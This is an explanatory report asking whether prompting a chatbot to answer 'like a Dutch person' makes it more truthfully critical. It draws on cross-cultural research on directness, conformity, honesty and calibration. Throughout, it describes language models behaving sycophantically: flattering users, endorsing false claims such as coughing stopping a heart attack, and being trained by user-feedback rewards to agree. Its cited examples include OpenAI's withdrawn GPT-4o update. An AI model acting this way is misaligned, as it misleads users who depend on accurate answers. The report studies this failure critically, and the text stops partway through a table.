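# Nationality Prompts and Model Candor: Does Asking a Model to Answer "Like a Dutch Person" Make It Disagree More Truthfully?

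## What does it mean to ask a model to answer like a Dutch person?

A nationality prompt is an instruction to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer as a person from a named country would, or to follow that country's speaking norms. People write such prompts because chatbots tend to flatter them and let their mistakes pass. The Dutch have a reputation for blunt speech, so users hope that a model imitating a Dutch speaker will disagree more readily and therefore tell them more of the truth. But disagreeing more readily doesn't necessarily make a model more truthful.

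A user of the Effective Altruism Forum shared a detailed example of such a prompt for ChatGPT. It begins with an instruction to "Use Dutch conversational norms" while still writing in American English. The next four lines list those norms: favoring directness and efficiency, skipping unnecessary politeness rituals, stating opinions clearly even when they are critical, and being as terse as possible without dropping relevant information.

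Most of the prompt is not about being Dutch. The author wants the model to name any content policy that stops it from answering. If a neutrality rule keeps it from having an opinion, it should pretend to hold those of a skeptical "voluntarist, rationalist, effective altruist", a second persona in addition to the Dutch one. The author also requests probabilities, obscure words, subtle puns, and dismissive replies to irritating questions. The model is explicitly told to correct the user whenever they write something "false, unsupported, or surprising" and, near the end, not to be sycophantic.

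So if ChatGPT starts correcting this user more often, the word "Dutch" is only one possible cause. The explicit instruction to point out false statements might be enough by itself, and so might the ban on sycophancy. Terseness could also make answers look franker than they are, since "perhaps" and "I can see why you'd think that" are easy to cut. Some of the instructions also conflict. The author wants frank speech but also wants the model to regularly say "as far as I can tell" where it fits, and that phrase is a hedge, meaning wording that weakens a claim. The author also asks the model to object to "surprising" statements as well as "false" ones, but many surprising statements are true, and a model that follows the instruction literally will object to those too.

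To find out which part of the prompt changes the model's answers, someone would have to remove the parts one at a time and ask the model the same questions after each change. Nobody in the forum thread reports doing this. One reader tried the prompt with ChatGPT 4.5 and found it more fun to use and possibly better for brainstorming. It is therefore unclear whether the nationality adds anything to the listed behaviors.

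In Cynddl's *Making AI chatbots friendly leads to mistakes and support of conspiracy theories* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, a commenter proposed a much shorter prompt, which tells the model that it is a Dutch person and should answer "with the directness stereotypical of people from the Netherlands". The prompt doesn't mention false claims and relies entirely on the Dutch label and a stereotype, which the commenter acknowledges as one. Someone else suggested "I am Dutch so give it to me straight", which makes the user Dutch instead of the model. A third idea was to run the conversation through a translator so that the main model works in Dutch, which the forum prompt rules out by requiring American English. Playing a Dutch speaker, addressing a Dutch listener and writing in Dutch are different interventions, and there is no reason to assume they have the same effect.

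### How the instruction reaches the model

A system prompt is text placed before a conversation to guide the model's behavior, and the model receives it again with every new message. Ordinary ChatGPT users can get much the same effect by typing instructions into a settings box. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the limits as 1,500 characters for free users and 5,000 for most paying users, and points developers to system messages for a similar result. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) compares these instructions to a default "working style". Filling in the box changes only the text the model receives and leaves the network and its learned parameters the same.

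A persona prompt is any instruction to answer as a described character, and a nationality prompt is one kind. ChatGPT comes with several ready-made personalities, including "Candid", "Efficient" and "Cynical". OpenAI says that choosing one changes how ChatGPT communicates but not what it can do. The company's sample answers mostly fit this claim. All seven versions answer yes when asked whether ants farm fungi. But when asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, the default version begins with "Technically… maybe" and the Candid version begins with "not really". The verdict shifted slightly along with the tone, though with one sample of each the difference may be chance. A test of a Dutch persona would need to check for the same kind of shift.

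The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users may change a model's tone and style implicitly, but that the model should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed to. A request to answer like a Dutch person, with no further instruction, should therefore change the model's tone and style but not its factual positions. However, the same post describes the Model Spec as a target that production models do not yet fully meet, so the Spec alone doesn't establish how a given prompt affects a model in practice.

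Some experienced users doubt that these prompts get below the surface. One commenter on *Do you even have a system prompt?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that system prompts adjust tone and format well, but that a standing request for criticism makes the model act like a critic without improving its criticism. The commenter preferred to ask for a check of a particular idea, and admitted that the whole view was mostly a prejudice backed by a little experimenting. Another participant, using a custom system prompt, asked Claude for the biblical story of Balaam. Claude told the story and then questioned the talking donkey, but not God, the angels, the prophecy or the curses. A third had given up on telling Claude not to flatter, because every wording that worked also brought out an "edgy" persona that seemed worse at estimating probabilities. These are anecdotes about models that newer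 ones have since replaced, but they describe a specific failure in which the model raises unhelpful objections because the prompt called for a skeptical character.

### Why a model would agree too much in the first place

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts or merits justify. Training is part of the cause. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a reward signal rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the ratings reflect what people like, and people like to hear that they are right, training rewards agreement even when it isn't justified.

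OpenAI ran into this in April 2025. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation at length in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*. An update to the GPT-4o model had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favors the more agreeable answer. As a stopgap, it added the line "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" to the system prompt, without mentioning a nationality. It still withdrew the update within days, which suggests it did not think the line had solved the problem.

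The problem extends beyond one bad update: Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *ELEPHANT* that preference datasets, the collections of human choices between answers that developers use in training, reward sycophantic behavior. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model gave up a correct answer to match a belief the user had stated. *ELEPHANT* defines sycophancy more broadly, as protecting the user's face too much, where face is the public self-image a person wants others to respect. This definition covers vague advice and unchallenged assumptions as well as plain agreement.

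A comparison of 11 models with human respondents on open-ended requests for advice found that the models avoided clear guidance in 84% of cases and the humans in 21%. The models left the user's framing of the problem unchallenged in 88% of cases and the humans in 60%. The gap in giving clear guidance is therefore more than twice the gap in challenging the framing. A prompt that demands directness would have more room to make a model's guidance clearer than to make it challenge the user's framing, and a user could easily mistake clearer guidance for an improvement in both.

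### What "candor" runs together

Candor means saying what one takes to be true, even when the listener will not like it. To do this well, a chatbot must get at least five things right, and it can fail at any one of them separately. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained five models to sound warmer. It includes a convenient test case, the false belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most ordinary models reject this claim, but a model retrained to sound warmer might call coughing "an interesting response" and describe the relief it can bring as marvelous.

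A model has to detect an error before it can correct it. Telling it to answer like a Dutch person doesn't add medical knowledge, so if it hasn't learned how coughing affects the heart, the instruction will only make its uninformed answer blunter.

A model that knows a user is wrong also has to say so. The warm models in the Oxford experiment were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce a user's false belief, yet they scored almost as well on two standard benchmarks. The most likely explanation is that they kept most of their knowledge but didn't use it in their answers. Versions retrained to be colder were as accurate as the originals or more so, which is encouraging if you hope a brusque persona will help. But retraining changes the model itself and a prompt doesn't, so we can't assume that prompts would have the same effect.

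Directness is how plainly the wording shows what the speaker means, so a direct sentence can still be false. Cheng and colleagues count hedging and vague suggestions as a kind of sycophancy, though they note that indirectness may fit the politeness norms of some cultures. On that measure, a prompt that removed every "perhaps" would make a model look less sycophantic even if the model caught no more errors. They separately score whether a model accepts flawed premises, and anyone testing Dutch prompts would need to do the same.

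The wording should also express the right amount of confidence. Calibration is the match between a speaker's expressed confidence and how often they are right. If a model makes a hundred claims with 80% confidence, about eighty should be true. Calibration can conflict with plainness, because a doubtful claim needs a hedge to be accurate. OpenAI lists personality and the calibrated expression of uncertainty as separate aspects of behavior that often need different training techniques and go wrong in different ways. Changing a model's personality therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be well calibrated.

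The last part is holding the position when the user pushes back. If the user replies "are you sure? I read it somewhere", nothing relevant has changed and the correction should stand. If the user produces good evidence, the model should give way. A commenter in the Hacker News thread described a coding model that refused to adapt a fast piece of code because it insisted that its own simpler approach was the fastest possible. It relented after running a speed test at the user's request. The model was plain but wrong at first, and it deserves praise for backing down.

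Published figures often combine several of these. Willison also quotes Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which reported in 2026 that 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance included sycophantic behavior, rising to 25% on relationships and 38% on spirituality. Those numbers came from an automatic classifier based on willingness to push back, firmness when challenged, praise in proportion to merit, and frank speech. A Dutch prompt might well lower such a figure, but we couldn't tell from the figure which of the four had changed.

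The difference between tone and truth is easiest to see with the replies side by side. Suppose a user writes that someone having a heart attack should call an ambulance and then cough hard, because coughing stops the attack. The advice to call is sound and the claim about coughing is false. These four replies are invented:

| Reply | Wording | Tone | The false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "Great plan! Calling for help and coughing hard covers everything." | Warm | Endorsed |
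| Hedged correction | "Calling is a good idea. I'm not certain coughing would do all that much, so it might perhaps be best not to rely on it." | Soft | Corrected, with too little confidence |
| Plain correction | "Yes, call the ambulance. Coughing doesn't stop a heart attack." | Direct and civil | Corrected |
| Rude, wrong objection | "Nonsense. Only a hypochondriac calls an ambulance for chest pain. Just cough." | Direct and rude | Left standing, while the sound advice comes under attack |

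The rude reply disagrees with the user, doesn't hedge and flatters nobody, but it is the most dangerous of the four. A tester who only counted objections would score it the same as the plain correction, and one who judged by tone might find it the most Dutch. The hedged correction sounds much less candid but gives far better advice. It is poorly calibrated, though, because its wording suggests that a settled matter is still open. The plain correction is as civil as the hedged one, so plain speech doesn't require rudeness.

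A test of a nationality prompt should show which of the five behaviors the prompt changes: noticing the error, saying so, saying so plainly, expressing the right confidence, or holding firm under pushback. It should also show whether they change in the right cases. A model that objects more to everything will catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, so the test needs both kinds of claim to distinguish this from better judgment.

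## How much does directness differ between cultures?

A nationality prompt is based on the assumption that a country has its own way of speaking, which a model can copy. Linguists have compared how people speak in different countries since the 1970s, and how much directness differs depends a good deal on what they compare. Wiercińska (2020), in *Moet het nou zo direct?*, a survey of Dutch and Polish speakers, cites the linguist Teun van Dijk's remark that English is direct next to Japanese and indirect next to Hebrew. Directness also depends on what the speaker is trying to do. The same person may be blunt when asking for the salt and very careful when criticizing a friend's business plan.

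### Face and the cost of a correction

Most of this research starts from the politeness theory that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1978 and reissued in 1987. They took the idea of face from the sociologist Erving Goffman and divided it into positive face, the wish for others to like and approve of you, and negative face, the wish to act freely without others imposing on you. A face-threatening act goes against one of these wishes. Telling people they are wrong threatens their positive face, while an order, a request or unsolicited advice threatens their negative face by pressing them to do something.

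Someone who is considering such an act has several options, which Brown and Levinson ranked from the plainest to the most cautious. Suppose a colleague is about to present a slide that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The wording here is invented:

| Strategy | What the speaker might say |
|---|---|
| Bald, on record | "That's wrong. The capital is Canberra." |
| Positive politeness (showing friendliness) | "Great slide! Let's just swap Sydney for Canberra." |
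| Negative politeness (avoiding imposition) | "Sorry to bother you, but might the capital be Canberra?" |
| Off record (hinting) | "I was reading about the parliament in Canberra the other day." |
| Not doing it | Nothing |

Bald speech isn't always rude. Strangers are usually grateful when someone shouts "Your headlights are on!" at them. The apologetic version sounds unsure, like the hedged correction about coughing. The hint is even riskier, because the colleague may miss it and present the slide anyway.

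Brown and Levinson thought that the choice depends on how heavy the threat is, and they wrote the weight as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition or insult the act is in that culture. The heavier the act, the further down the table the speaker goes.

If each term runs from 1 to 5, contradicting someone might have an R of 3. With a close friend, D and P are both 1, so the weight is 5 and a cheerful "let's just swap" will do. With the head of the company, D might be 3 and P might be 5, so the weight is 11 and the speaker apologizes, hints or keeps quiet. In a culture where contradicting people is a small matter, with an R of 1, the weights drop to 3 and 9. The speaker is plainer with both people but still much more careful with the boss. These numbers are made up, and Brown and Levinson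 provided no way of measuring the three terms, so only the ordering is meaningful.

The formula gives some support to the hope behind Dutch prompts. Silence is one of the speaker's options, so lowering R not only changes the wording but also leads some people who would have kept quiet to speak up. But the formula doesn't account for whether the speaker is right, so a lower R would bring out mistaken objections too. A prompt that only mentions a nationality also leaves D and P unspecified, so the model has to guess whether it is talking to a friend or to its boss.

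Blum-Kulka, in *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, quotes Brown and Levinson's suggestion that a norm of sincerity might give a culture a low R (how much of an imposition it considers an act to be), because sincere disapproval then threatens face less. Blum-Kulka's example is Israel, where Hebrew speakers call straight talk *dugri* and associate it with honesty and solidarity.

Brown and Levinson believed that people everywhere have both kinds of face, but many linguists have disputed this. Koutlaki (2002) analyzed two recorded conversations in Persian, along with interviews with native speakers, and described a notion of face consisting of pride and honor, neither of which is quite the same as a wish to be left alone. Wiercińska collects other cases that don't fit the theory well. Speakers of Igbo, a Nigerian language, don't find directness intrusive, and they see keeping one's distance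 as turning away from the whole community. In Polish, directness can be a sign of closeness. Some critics therefore suspect that the link between indirectness and politeness comes from the manners of the English-speaking elite.

One reply is that only the basic wants have to be universal. Each culture can decide what counts as an imposition and how much it matters (R), and even Koutlaki keeps the notion of face while changing what goes into it. This saves the theory, but if researchers can adjust R for every country until the formula matches how people there talk, the formula doesn't explain much. It is still useful as a list of things to hold constant in a comparison: who is speaking to whom, and what they are trying to do.

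### High-context and low-context cultures

Business writers tend to prefer a simpler scheme by the anthropologist Edward T. Hall. In a high-context culture, people leave much of a message unsaid because the listener can work it out from the situation and the relationship, while in a low-context culture they put it into words. Japan is the standard example of a high-context culture, and the Netherlands usually counts as low-context.

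Wiercińska suggests that low-context speakers may tend to be indirect, at least when making requests. Earlier research had found that Dutch speakers prefer indirect forms, and Wiercińska thinks low context may be the reason, since speakers have to express courtesy in words if listeners don't infer it from the situation. Poles, whose culture Wiercińska calls high-context, can use a bare command because both people already understand their relationship. The label "low-context" can therefore explain both bluntness and indirectness, which makes it a poor basis for predictions.

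The scheme's users also disagree about how to classify countries. The business author Erin Meyer draws on Hall in *The Culture Map* (2014), and *Experimental Contrastive Pragmatics Using Robots* (Fischer and Depka Prondzinska, 2020) reports that Meyer lists Poland as a direct culture, along with Denmark and Germany. In *A Critique of Hall's Contexting Model* (2008), Peter Cardon reviewed 224 articles from business and technical communication journals. Few of the articles had tested Hall's ideas, and the most frequently run tests failed to support many of those ideas, particularly the ones about directness.

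### What the speech act project measured

Better evidence comes from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, whose researchers gave the same written situations to speakers of different languages. These included German, Danish, Hebrew, Canadian French, Argentinian Spanish and several varieties of English, but not Dutch. The project's main book came out in 1989. In *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics*, House and Kádár call that year a turning point for the field because linguists now had a systematic way to compare languages. Juliane House was one of the project's researchers.

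The researchers used a discourse-completion task, a short written dialogue with a gap for the respondent to fill. In one item, a student needs to cook dinner but a roommate has left the kitchen in a mess, and the respondent writes what the student says. The researchers then sorted the requests into nine levels of directness.

The first five levels are direct: a command ("Clean up the kitchen"), an announced request ("I'm asking you to clean up"), a softened announcement ("I'd like to ask you to clean up"), a statement of duty ("You'll have to clean up"), and a statement of what the speaker wants ("I'd like you to clean up"). The next two are conventionally indirect, meaning that people recognize them as requests even though they don't literally ask for anything to be done: "How about cleaning up?" and "Could you clean up?" The last two are strong hints ("You've left the kitchen in a mess")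 and mild hints ("I have people coming tonight").

Conventionally indirect requests were the most common kind in every language the project compared in detail, but the languages differed in how often people used other kinds. Argentinian Spanish and Hebrew speakers made the most direct requests and Australian English speakers the fewest, with Canadian French and German in between. According to *Australian English Requests*, a summary by CARLA, a language research center at the University of Minnesota, 90% of requests in Australian English were indirect. Most used "could you", "would you" or "would you mind". CARLA adds that Australians aren't necessarily more polite than anyone else.

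That warning is consistent with Blum-Kulka's best-known result that people rated "could you" requests as more polite than hints. Hints are more indirect, so indirectness is not the same thing as politeness. Blum-Kulka argues that a hint also imposes on listeners, because they have to work out what the speaker wants. Americans rated hints as more polite than Israelis did, so culture affects the ratings. Blum-Kulka left open whether clarity is a part of politeness everywhere or only matters more in some places.

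Hints can also fail. Wiercińska retells a case from the linguists Karen Grainger and Sara Mills, in which a Zimbabwean woman complained to one of them about a long walk and wondered aloud about taking a bus. The linguist had come by car but didn't realize until the next day that her friend had been asking for a lift.

House later summarized years of work on German and English as five contrasts. According to House, German speakers tend to be direct, to talk about themselves rather than the other person, to focus on the content of the conversation rather than the person addressed, to spell things out, and to make up wording for the occasion instead of using set phrases. English speakers tend the other way on all five. The Australian "could you" is one such set phrase. The contrast between content and addressee seems closest to what users want from a Dutch prompt, and House treats it as separate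 from directness. But House meant all five as tendencies, and the German results don't automatically apply to the Dutch.

A discourse-completion task also has weaknesses. Respondents write instead of speaking, have plenty of time, and risk nothing if they choose the wrong words. They may put down what they think a person ought to say. For example, Fischer and Depka Prondzinska, who used such a task as a first step, asked a German respondent what to tell a passenger whose train was two hours late. The respondent wrote a polite announcement and then remarked that an apology, a note about refunds and a drinks voucher would be a nice addition. House and Kádár still defend elicited answers as no less important than natural conversation, since a researcher could wait a long time for the same situation to come up in several languages.

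A bigger problem for this report is that the project studied requests and apologies, not disagreement. Ruytenbeek notes in *Indirectness* that research on indirectness in general has had "a clear focus" on requests. In Brown and Levinson's terms, a request mainly threatens the listener's freedom, while a correction threatens their standing. People who are used to blunt requests may still find it hard to tell others they are wrong.

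### Bad news and criticism

Fischer and Depka Prondzinska studied bad news and criticism, which are closer to corrections. The idea for their first experiment came from a Danish university's IT desk, where staff said things like "we can't help you" instead of the "I'm sorry, but…" that Fischer, who grew up in Germany, had expected. In three written tasks, about the late train, missing chocolate and a missed bus, Danes more often just stated the facts and Germans more often apologized or expressed regret, though both groups did some of each.

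The researchers then asked people online to choose a type of chocolate for an imaginary year's supply, and showed them a video of a small robot saying that their choice wasn't available. One version of the robot only gave the facts. The other said it was "really sorry" and added "unfortunately" and "I'm afraid". A robot was useful because it delivers a message the same way each time. The questionnaire was completed by 372 people, including 196 native speakers of German, 55 of English and 40 of Danish.

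People rated the apologetic robot as friendlier, warmer, more polite and more engaging. The Danes marked the version without apologies down the most for friendliness and politeness, so people who often leave out apologies themselves, as Danes do, may still miss them. Fischer and Depka Prondzinska also conclude that apologies sound formal to Danes. That conclusion is less convincing, because the Danes' formality ratings differed from everyone else's for both versions of the robot, and the apologies had no clear effect on formality overall.

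For the second experiment, helpers in Denmark, Germany and Poland described two start-up ideas, a meal-sharing service and a shop selling clothes for cats, to friends and relatives and noted their reactions. The Germans criticized the cat clothes most openly. The Danes always toned their criticism down and tended to hint at it, while the Poles only hinted. Meyer's book puts all three countries in the direct group. According to Wiercińska, Poles also use plenty of bare commands in informal conversation, so a habit of direct requests evidently doesn't have to extend to criticism.

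In the start-up exercise, Germans were softer than Danes when they gave bad news but blunter when they criticized an idea. If this pattern is real, it makes little sense to rank the two countries on a single scale of directness. The evidence is only suggestive, because the exercise included just six people per country, all of them friends or relatives of the helpers.

The researchers next turned these reactions into feedback for the robot to give in English after a short quiz on leadership. All 236 respondents got praise for one task and criticism for another, each modeled on a different country's style. Danes, Germans and Poles all liked the German-style criticism least, and the Danes gave it the lowest marks for friendliness, politeness and empathy. The styles differed in several ways, including humor, so bluntness may not be the only reason. The quiz questions also had no obvious right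 answers, so the experiment measured how people feel about criticism but couldn't test whether blunter critics are more often correct.

### How direct are the Dutch?

The Dutch reputation for directness is easy to document, but two guides for foreigners contradict each other on whether it extends to refusing requests. IamExpat's *The perks of Dutch directness* opens with the Dutch consultant Fons Trompenaars, who tries not to ask Dutch audiences for criticism because it feels like "being machine-gunned". It also says the Dutch answer requests for favors with a bare "no". Expat Centre Leiden's *How to Communicate* agrees that the Dutch respect frank criticism, but says they are "not very good at saying 'No'" and may stall or predict insurmountable problems instead.

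Wiercińska observes that what people know about Dutch directness comes mostly from tourist guides and advice for business travelers. Scholarly work also draws on these sources. Wiercińska, for example, cites the *Xenophobe's Guide to the Dutch* when writing that the Dutch are direct in content.

The few studies that have tested the Dutch reputation for directness give it little support. *A Dutch dose of dissent* (2020) reports a survey of 133 Dutch students that measured how much they like to argue, how verbally aggressive they are and how personally they take conflict. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they were no keener on arguing than American students. They mostly saw arguing as useful and enjoyable, but they also cared about being considerate, which kept their aggression in check. This is the most relevant comparison, but it relies on students' descriptions of themselves, and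 someone who enjoys arguing in general might still not correct a professor.

Depuydt and Demaeght (2008), in *On Some Speech Acts and Communication Patterns in Flanders and the Netherlands*, asked specifically about disagreement. They are both Flemish, from the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, where people think of the typical Dutchman as very direct, sometimes rude and a bit of a know-it-all. So they expected large differences. They asked people who work with language, such as translators and journalists, how others in their country politely disagree, and let them tick as many answers as they liked:

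| Way of disagreeing | Netherlands (9 people) | Flanders (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I see what you mean, but I think that…" | 67% | 94% |
| "(No), I disagree" | 67% | 83% |
| A direct "No" | 44% | 50% |
| Saying nothing | 22% | 22% |

The differences between the Dutch and the Flemish are small, and if anything the Flemish appear more direct. The Dutch informants fit their reputation for directness even less when turning down invitations. Six of the nine ticked a vague excuse, five ticked a short invented one, and only three ticked a plain "I don't feel like it". On this point, at least, the Leiden guide seems more accurate.

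Depuydt and Demaeght treat their results as general tendencies, and nine people are too few to settle much. More than a hundred people opened the Dutch questionnaire, but hardly any finished it. The Dutch informants were between 40 and 60 years old, while the Flemish informants averaged 24, and many in both groups repeated the examples in the questions. The questionnaire asked for *polite* ways to disagree, which may have kept informants from reporting rude ones.

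Some of the Dutch reputation for directness may come from how Dutch people speak English. De Bodt's *Dutch directness* summarizes a 2002 doctoral thesis by Berna Hendriks at the University of Nijmegen, which compared requests by English speakers, Dutch speakers and Dutch learners of English. Hendriks did not find the Dutch too direct, but the learners softened their English requests less than native speakers did and used fewer typically English markers of politeness. De Bodt thinks English listeners might hear these small differences as Dutch directness. If so, a model that writes fluent English in the style of a "Dutch person" could copy habits that come partly from speaking a second language.

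It isn't clear that Dutch people connect directness with honesty. Wiercińska asked 207 Dutch and 134 Polish people to define directness in their own words. Only 19% of the Dutch mentioned honesty, against 37% of the Poles. The Dutch wrote more about how people say things than about what they say, and many complained of commands, missing question forms and people who put themselves above others. Only six Dutch respondents called directness a good thing. This was a pilot survey in which 188 of the Dutch respondents had a higher education, and it collected opinions about the word, so it doesn't measure how honest or blunt anyone is. Still, if a model has learned the word "direct" from Dutch people like these, telling it to be direct might do more to make it bossy than to make it frank.

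These researchers measured requests, or asked people to describe themselves, their compatriots or a word. None of them recorded Dutch people disagreeing in everyday conversation. The Dutch may contradict each other more than other people do, but the evidence is mostly anecdotes from people who sell advice about the Dutch or live among them.

Directness also varies a lot within any one country. House and Kádár place subgroups defined by region, class, age, sex and profession below the national level of culture, and think linguists should study both levels. People who share a language can also differ in directness. Uruguayans make more tentative requests than Spaniards, according to *A contrastive study of conventional indirectness in Spanish*, though both become more indirect with people they know less well. In the survey of Dutch students, men were more verbally aggressive than women, and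 those in vocational education argued less constructively than those in or preparing for university. A prompt that asks for "a Dutch person" doesn't specify which kind of Dutch person, so two models could follow it equally well and produce quite different speakers, such as a retired professor writing to a stranger and a teenager teasing a friend.

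## Are people from more direct cultures more truthful?

Anyone who asks for a Dutch persona to get truthful answers assumes that direct people are also truthful. The obvious test would be to measure both traits in the same people across many countries, but researchers have instead compared countries on separate parts of candor: whether people contradict a group that is wrong, avoid agreeing with everything, stay honest when lying would benefit them, and match their confidence to the evidence.

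If the assumption is right, the more direct countries should do better on these. But nobody has a reliable ranking of countries by directness to check this against. Linguists have fairly good grounds for calling English more direct than Japanese, and German more direct than English, but the claim that the Dutch are direct rests mostly on reputation.

### Contradicting a group that is wrong

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed students a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. People who did this alone almost never made a mistake. But Asch put each participant in a group of helpers posing as participants. In the best-known version, the helpers all named the same wrong line in 12 of the 18 rounds, and participants went along with them in 37% of those 12 rounds.

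The task measures whether people say what they see when everyone else disagrees. It doesn't test whether they can spot an error, since almost anyone can spot this one. That makes it a decent model of a chatbot that knows the answer but gives in anyway. One important difference is that a chatbot usually faces a single mistaken user, and Asch found that people hardly yielded at all to a majority of one or two.

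Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments of this kind, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants gave the group's wrong answer 29% of the time, and averages in individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. Bond and Smith then looked up how individualist each country was, meaning how far people there put their own goals ahead of those of their family, workplace or other groups. The scores came from three large surveys, including one by the consultant Fons Trompenaars.

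On all three surveys, people in more individualist countries conformed less, and individualism affected conformity more than the size of the majority did. This is the best support for the idea behind nationality prompts, because it suggests that people in some countries are more willing to contradict a group. But individualism and the details of the experiments together accounted for only about 18% to 24% of the variation in the results, depending on the survey.

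Results for individual countries don't track directness closely. Bond and Smith found only one Dutch experiment that met their criteria, and it produced about as much conformity as Asch's. The only German one produced less. Japanese students, who should have conformed most, conformed less than Americans in one experiment, perhaps because the others in the group were strangers. In another, Japanese students conformed much more among friends than among strangers. Because 97 of the 133 experiments were American, the results for most other countries rest on one or two studies. Bond and Smith put the margin of error for one of Asch's own results at 10 percentage points either way.

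National habits also change. Conformity in the American experiments fell steadily after the early 1950s, so even a perfect imitation of "an American" would conform more or less depending on the decade it was based on.

Bond and Smith add that "conformity" may be an unfair word for what some participants did. Where people value harmony, agreeing in public while privately disagreeing can count as tact. Those who yielded therefore didn't necessarily have worse judgment than those who held out, though a tactful wrong answer still doesn't help a user who wants candor. FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter from an open-science teaching project, also warns that judgments of line length may not represent other judgments. Bond and Smith expected culture to matter more for opinions, which is where a user with a bad business plan would need pushback.

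### Agreeing with everything

Some people tend to agree with statements on a questionnaire whatever they say, which survey researchers call acquiescence. If someone ticks "agree" next to both "I enjoy arguments" and "I avoid arguments", the answers reflect how that person fills in forms more than how they feel about arguments. Acquiescence is a response bias, a general tendency to agree or object regardless of the claim.

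In 2006 the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing compared such habits in a mail survey across 26 countries and found major differences. They were related to how far people accept hierarchy, how collectivist and extraverted they are, and how uncomfortable uncertainty makes them. Directness was not among these traits, so the survey can't show that blunter countries agree less. At best, individualism could again serve as a stand-in for directness. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) introduces the problem of comparing survey answers across cultures to general readers.

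The language of the questionnaire also affected people's answers. They chose the middle of the scale more often when answering in English and the ends more often in their native language. The same opinion may therefore look stronger in a person's native language than in English.

Acquiescence is related to one part of candor, the readiness to object. It has little to do with whether the objections are correct, because most survey statements about attitudes have no correct answer.

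A country also probably doesn't have one fixed level of agreeableness for a model to copy. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (*The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, 2006) found that national differences changed with the question format. Harzing, Brown and colleagues (*Response style differences in cross-national research*, 2012) point out that response styles vary between individuals as well as countries.

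This bias also weakens some of the evidence on directness itself. In the survey that found Dutch students no keener on arguing than Americans, both groups described themselves. If Americans tick "agree" more readily than the Dutch do, their scores will overstate how keen they are on arguing, which could hide a real difference.

### Staying honest when lying pays

Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, gave 2,568 students in 23 countries a chance to lie for money. Each student rolled a die twice in a cup, out of others' sight, and reported the first roll. A report of 1 paid one unit of money, adjusted to local prices. A 2 paid two units, and so on up to 5, but a 6 paid nothing.

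Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the average claim shows how much a group lied. It would be 2.5 units if everyone were honest and 5 if everyone lied as much as possible. A milder way to cheat is to report whichever of the two rolls pays more. Students who do this have seen the number they report, and may find the lie easier to excuse. If everyone did it, the average would be 3.47.

The averages ranged from 2.96 in the most honest country to 3.96 in the least honest, so students in every country lied somewhat, but less than they could have. Gächter and Schulz compared the averages with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud from 2003, when the students were still children. Students claimed more in countries with more rule-breaking (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match). Those countries also had fewer students who seemed fully honest, but they did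 not clearly have more who lied to the maximum.

The estimates of full honesty, which ranged from 4% to 87%, are rough. Each is six times the share of students who reported rolling a 6. With about 110 students per country, chance in the die rolls could easily move a country's figure by 15 points.

The experiment tests the most basic part of candor, which is whether people say what they believe is true. It leaves out the social part, because reporting a die roll doesn't contradict or embarrass anyone. A student could report the rolls honestly and still tell a friend that a bad poem is good.

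Honesty doesn't closely match directness here either. On the index of rule-breaking, which runs from about -3 (least) to about 3 (most), the Netherlands and the United Kingdom both score -2.9 and Germany scores -2.6. Based on these scores, one would expect Dutch, British and German students to be about equally honest, even though people think of them as speaking very differently.

Claims were also lower in more individualist countries (a correlation of -0.65). But individualism is a poor measure of directness. On the scale that Gächter and Schulz used, Britain scores 89 for individualism, the Netherlands 80 and Germany 67, yet Juliane House found Germans more direct in speech than English speakers. This also weakens the argument from the Asch experiments. Individualist countries tend to have less corruption and better institutions too, and any of these might explain their students' honesty,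 even if directness plays no part.

### Being as sure as the facts allow

In *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989) tested how well people's confidence matched their knowledge. Earlier work had found that several Asian groups, including Malays, Indonesians and Hong Kong Chinese, were more overconfident than British respondents. Yates and colleagues asked 62 people in China and 44 in the United States the same 29 questions, such as whether potatoes grow better in cool or warm climates. After choosing an answer, each person gave a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. The researchers later tested 92 Japanese students on a different set of questions.

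All three groups were overconfident. The typical Chinese respondent's average confidence was 13 percentage points higher than their share of correct answers, compared with 7 points for the typical American and 8 for the typical Japanese respondent.

But overconfidence is only part of accuracy. Yates and colleagues scored each answer with a formula that compares the stated probability, f, with the outcome, d, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

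score = (f − d)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who is 80% sure and right scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and someone who is 80% sure and wrong scores 0.64. Someone who guesses every time and admits it by writing 50% scores 0.25. About three in ten Chinese participants and over a third of American participants scored 0.25 or worse.

The average score splits into three parts. One depends only on the share of correct answers. Another is miscalibration, which makes the score worse. The remaining part is discrimination, which here means giving different probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, and it makes the score better:

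average score = outcome variation − discrimination + miscalibration

With everyone's answers pooled, the figures were:

| | Chinese respondents | American respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variation | 0.2174 | 0.2189 |
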